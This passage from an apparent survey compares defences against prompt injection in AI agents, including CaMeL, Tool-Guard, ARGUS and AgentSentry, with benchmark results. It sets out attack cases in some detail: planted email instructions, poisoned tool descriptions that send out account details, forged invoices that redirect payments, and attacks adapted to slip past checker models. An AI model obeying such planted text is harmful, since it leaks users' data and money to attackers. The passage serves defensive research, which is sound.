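Another test used 36 attacks adapted to AgentSentry. Of these, 19 worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry blocked 17 of the 19. The two that succeeded gave a false recipient as an ordinary fact, with no instruction for the probe to detect. With so few cases, the true share of attacks like these 19 that get past AgentSentry could be anywhere from about 1% to 33%.

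### Planning before reading

A system can also keep the planted text away from the component that decides what to do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes such a system, called CaMeL. According to Dhouib and colleagues, CaMeL fixes the sequence of steps from the user's request alone and enforces its rules outside the model.

Suppose a user writes, "Send the guest list to the caterer. Ana emailed me the address." A planning model that sees only this request writes a short program:

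```
email   = latest_email(sender="Ana")
address = read(email, "the caterer's address")
send_email(to=address, attach="guests.xlsx")
```

Ordinary software runs the program line by line. For the second line, it gives Ana's email to a separate reading model, which has no tools and can only return an address. If the email contains a planted instruction to also forward the user's invoices, the reading model may be fooled, but the program has no step that forwards invoices and the reading model can't add one.

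The planted text could still make the reading model return the attacker's address, which would send the guest list to the attacker. The software therefore records that the address came from an email and checks a rule before sending anything. A rule might let private files go to the user's contacts but require the user's approval for anyone else. The separation prevents new steps, but protection against false data depends on these rules, which someone has to write. A strict rule will also block some legitimate emails.

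*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two roles less strictly. The agent reads everything and proposes tool calls. For each call, a second model that doesn't see the outside text checks whether the agent's role permits the tool, whether the action serves the user's goal and whether the arguments match the request. If a call fails a check, the agent gets an explanation and one chance to revise the call.

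With their checker, Ying and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.65% and an average loss of 1.45% in completed tasks. But only one of their seven attack texts was a demanding test. It made the undefended agent obey planted instructions in 45% of cases, while the other six did so in fewer than 4%. The attacks were hand-written, and none adapted to the checker. The design also has a gap, because the agent's revised call runs unchecked.

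### Separating tools from poisoned descriptions

CaMeL's planning model still has to know which tools exist, so an attacker who controls a tool description can reach it directly. Shi and colleagues designed Tool-Guard for this case. In their earlier example, the description of a backup tool tells the agent to email the account details to an outside address before any transfer. Tool-Guard would handle this as follows:

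1. The model sees all the tools and proposes the email.
2. Two checks examine the proposal, one for whether it fits the user's request and the steps so far, and one for whether its arguments come from the request or earlier results. Neither check sees the tool descriptions.
3. The email fails, so the harness doesn't send it. It moves the email tool to a separate list.
4. The model plans again, once with each list. The planted instruction is in one list and the email tool is in the other, so the instruction can no longer influence how the model uses that tool.
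5. The model finds no use for the email tool by itself and proposes the transfer from the other list.

The email tool stays available in case the user later asks the agent to send a message. In tests without an attack, agents completed 72% of tasks with Tool-Guard but only 56% with the two checks alone. The attack success rate was 2.1% in both cases. The checks therefore stop the attacks, and the separate lists mainly help the agent complete its tasks.

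Averaged over five repetitions, attacks succeeded in 1.5% of cases with GPT-4o and 0.8% with GPT-4o-mini. Tool-Guard used about 1.4 times as many tokens and took 3.7 times as long. Shi and colleagues also tested programs that repeatedly rewrote the poisoned description to get past the checks. The best succeeded in 15.5% of tasks without the defence and 2.1% with it. They ran this test on GPT-4o-mini, which was among the models least affected by poisoned descriptions, so the attacks might have succeeded more often on a more susceptible model.

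### When the document decides what to do

Weng and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to do what Alice asked in her email. A planner given only this request can't write the steps, because they are in the email. The agent can't carry out the request if the system treats the email purely as data, but if the system lets the email determine the steps, anyone who can alter the email can change them.

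Many ordinary requests depend partly on content the agent reads while carrying them out. When a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, the user specifies a payment, but the amount and account come from the bill. A coding agent asked to fix a reported bug has to take its goal from the report.

AgentLure, the benchmark by Weng and colleagues, consists of such tasks. Four heavy users of agents wrote 40 requests that leave out a necessary detail, then wrote eight attacks for each request. The attacks might change an argument, invent a condition or add a harmful step to a skill, and each is worded to fit the task. The agent and ARGUS, the researchers' own defence, both ran on GPT-4o-mini.

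| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks done without an attack | Tasks done under attack | Tokens used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% | 1.00× |
| Mark outside text with delimiters | 34.7% | 92.5% | 40.6% | 0.96× |
| Allow only tools the request needs | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 0.81× |
| ACE (plans from the request, then restricts calls to the plan) | 11.6% | 80.0% | 35.3% | 1.26× |
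| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% | 1.27× |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% | 1.24× |

Of the defences in this comparison, ACE is the most similar to CaMeL, which was not included. ACE stopped more than half of the attacks that had succeeded without it, but it also blocked some ordinary tasks, and more than a tenth of attacks still worked. A fixed plan can allow a payment without specifying who should receive it.

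### Tracing an action to its evidence

ARGUS lets documents influence what the agent does but requires a good reason for each action. It records the provenance of every piece of context and every action, linking each to whatever led to it. In the earlier example, the electricity bill contains a planted instruction to send the same amount to a second account as a service charge.

1. From the user's request, ARGUS writes down limits that the task must respect, for example that the agent may pay the bill but not change what the user asked for.
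2. When the agent opens the bill, a model labels each part of it as benign or anomalous. The amount due and the supplier's account are benign. Nothing earlier in the session supports the service charge, so the note is anomalous.
3. The agent proposes a payment to the second account. ARGUS traces the account number back to the anomalous note.
4. A further check asks whether the benign parts alone would justify this payment. They don't, so ARGUS blocks it and tells the agent to verify the payee.
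5. The agent proposes paying the supplier. The benign parts justify this and it stays within the limits, so ARGUS lets it through.

The limits in the first step resemble pinned constraints, because text that arrives later isn't supposed to change them.

On AgentLure, ARGUS cut the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8% and lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 92.5% to 87.5%. That difference is only two tasks out of 40, so the true loss could be smaller or considerably larger. Weng and colleagues emphasise how small the loss is, but under attack the agent completed only 34.1% of tasks with ARGUS, slightly fewer than with no defence, so an attacker who can't redirect a payment may still be able to stop the agent from making it.

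ARGUS keeps the provenance record in software, but a language model assigns the labels and must read the planted text to do so. When Weng and colleagues removed the labelling, attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time, almost as often as with no defence. So most of the protection depends on the model correctly judging which parts of a document belong there.

ARGUS also can't verify that a document is genuine. In one failure, the attacker forged a whole invoice. Its account number was consistent with everything else the agent had read, so the payment to the attacker passed ARGUS's evidence check. Weng and colleagues recommend signed records and comparison with other records to catch such forgeries.

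### Limiting what the agent can do

A permission limit works even when an attack has completely fooled the model. If an agent has no tool for sending emails, no instruction can make it send one. In the chain of three factors described earlier, a permission limit lowers the chance that the harness permits the action, sometimes to zero.

The limit can depend on what the agent has read. For example, a harness could let a coding agent use the network and the project's access keys until the agent opens a stranger's bug report, then block both for the rest of the session. The agent could still read the code and write a fix. A second process, which never sees the report, could publish the fix after someone has reviewed it. OpenAI followed similar reasoning when it separated the stages of its own workflow after Novee's attacks.

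Such limits are hard to set well. In the AgentLure tests, a model chose the permitted tools from the user's request. This cut the attack success rate to 8.8%, but agents completed only 65% of ordinary tasks, because the request often didn't show which tools they would need. The limits also didn't stop attacks that used a permitted tool. For example, an agent paying a bill needs the payment tool, which the planted service charge also uses. Limiting the recipients or the amount would help more than limiting the tools.

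In AgentDojo tests by Zhang and colleagues, the same kind of limit affected models very differently. With GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 26.2% to 5.6% and the share of ordinary tasks completed from 78% to 72%. With Qwen3-Max, no attack succeeded because the limit blocked nearly everything the agent tried to do, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 86% to 6%.

With approval prompts, the harness asks the user before allowing a risky action. They work best when they are rare and the user can judge the action from what is on the screen, as with a $4,000 payment to an unfamiliar account. They work badly for a command that runs a setup script, because the harmful part may be inside the script. Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue and automation bias (the tendency to trust what a machine proposes) as the typical problems of agents that rely on human approval.

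Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a week and one of those requests is harmful. A user who examines one request in ten carefully and accepts the rest has a 10% chance of catching it. If the harness asked only when an action depended on outside text and couldn't easily be undone, it might ask five times a week, and the user could examine every request. Provenance records like those in ARGUS could help select these actions, although a labelling error would then mean the user is never asked.

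### Attackers who know the defence

A fixed set of attacks shows how well a defence handles known techniques. Real attackers can study a published defence and change their text until it works. The developers of four of these defences tested this themselves:

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adapted attacks that succeed | What the attacker could do |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| MINE, short texts | 0.6% | 4.8% | Use the algorithm and settings to write two planted passages |
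| MINE, long texts | 0.4% | 23.2% | The same |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 5.9% | Study the whole design and the record of each earlier attempt, then rewrite once |
| Tool-Guard | 0% | 2.1% | Let a program rewrite the tool description repeatedly |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 10.5% | Aim at particular parts of the defence |

The rows come from different benchmarks, so they shouldn't be ranked. AgentSentry's 10.5% also counts only attacks that had worked on an undefended agent, which makes it look worse by comparison.

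The ARGUS test gave its attackers the most information. They received every prompt the defence uses, its rules for blocking actions and, for each case, the reason it had stopped the original attack. Their overall success rate rose by only about two percentage points, but for attacks hidden in messages between agents, it rose from 1 in 40 to 6 in 40. Such messages normally contain claims about what someone else wants, so a false claim is harder to recognise.

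Even this attacker was limited, because the researchers tested each rewritten attack only once, whereas a real attacker could keep trying. The people who wrote the attacks had also built the benchmark, and a team that wants its own defence to work has little reason to spend months trying to break it. The 5.9% is better evidence than the 3.8%, but a determined attacker might exceed both rates.

RAISED's 1.0% and AgentVisor's 0.65% were measured against fixed attacks, so they could greatly understate the risk from an attacker who adapts. MINE's rate on long texts was more than 50 times higher once the attacker adapted. The increase could be much smaller for RAISED, because it doesn't rely on the planted text being off-topic, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

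Rival researchers' tests are a useful check on a defence because rivals have no stake in making it look good, though they may have a stake in making it look bad. DRIFT and Progent, both recent, were among the five defences that did poorly against the poisoned tool descriptions of Shi and colleagues. The ARGUS and AgentSentry studies both found that MELON stops most attacks but also prevents many ordinary tasks. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, for example, MELON cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 78% to 57%. The finding that MELON makes an agent much less useful is fairly reliable because it appears on two benchmarks.

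### Better training or safer systems?

Researchers disagree about whether training can make agents safe enough or whether the system around the model has to guarantee safety.

One argument for training is that only a model can judge what a document means. No simple rule separates a legitimate setup command from a harmful one, but a good model can often tell them apart. Training also adds little overhead when the agent runs, and it has produced large improvements. Single attack attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on the shared benchmark, and RAISED kept nearly all of Gemma's usefulness. If these improvements continue, strict separation may prevent more useful work than harm for most users.

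The argument for system design is that an attacker needs only one text that works. A trained model gives no assurance about texts that nobody has tested, but a program without a step for forwarding invoices won't forward them, whatever the email contains and whichever model the company uses.

Only some of these defences can offer a guarantee. AgentVisor, Tool-Guard, AgentSentry and ARGUS add software around the agent, but each relies on a language model for an important judgement, so each can fail in the same way as a trained model. CaMeL's separation and withheld permissions avoid this weakness because software enforces them, but they cover only the actions that someone thought to restrict. They fit best when the user's request already determines the steps.

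The choice therefore depends partly on the task. An agent that summarises web pages and has no other tools can do only limited damage, so a well-trained model may be enough. An agent that can send money or publish code needs limits in software, because a 0.2% failure rate is too high when one failure could empty an account. Tasks like handling Alice's email fall between these, because strict separation would prevent the work and the agent has to rely on a model's judgement. Dhouib and colleagues, who favour training, describe RAISED as one layer of protection, not a substitute for access control, sandboxing or tools with few privileges.

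Neither approach deals well with false facts. Both adapted attacks that got past AgentSentry supplied a wrong recipient, and the forged invoice that defeated ARGUS supplied a wrong account. These documents contained no command that a better-trained model could recognise, and the user had asked for a payment. To catch the error, the system would have to check the account against a record that the attacker couldn't have changed, such as the user's payment last month.
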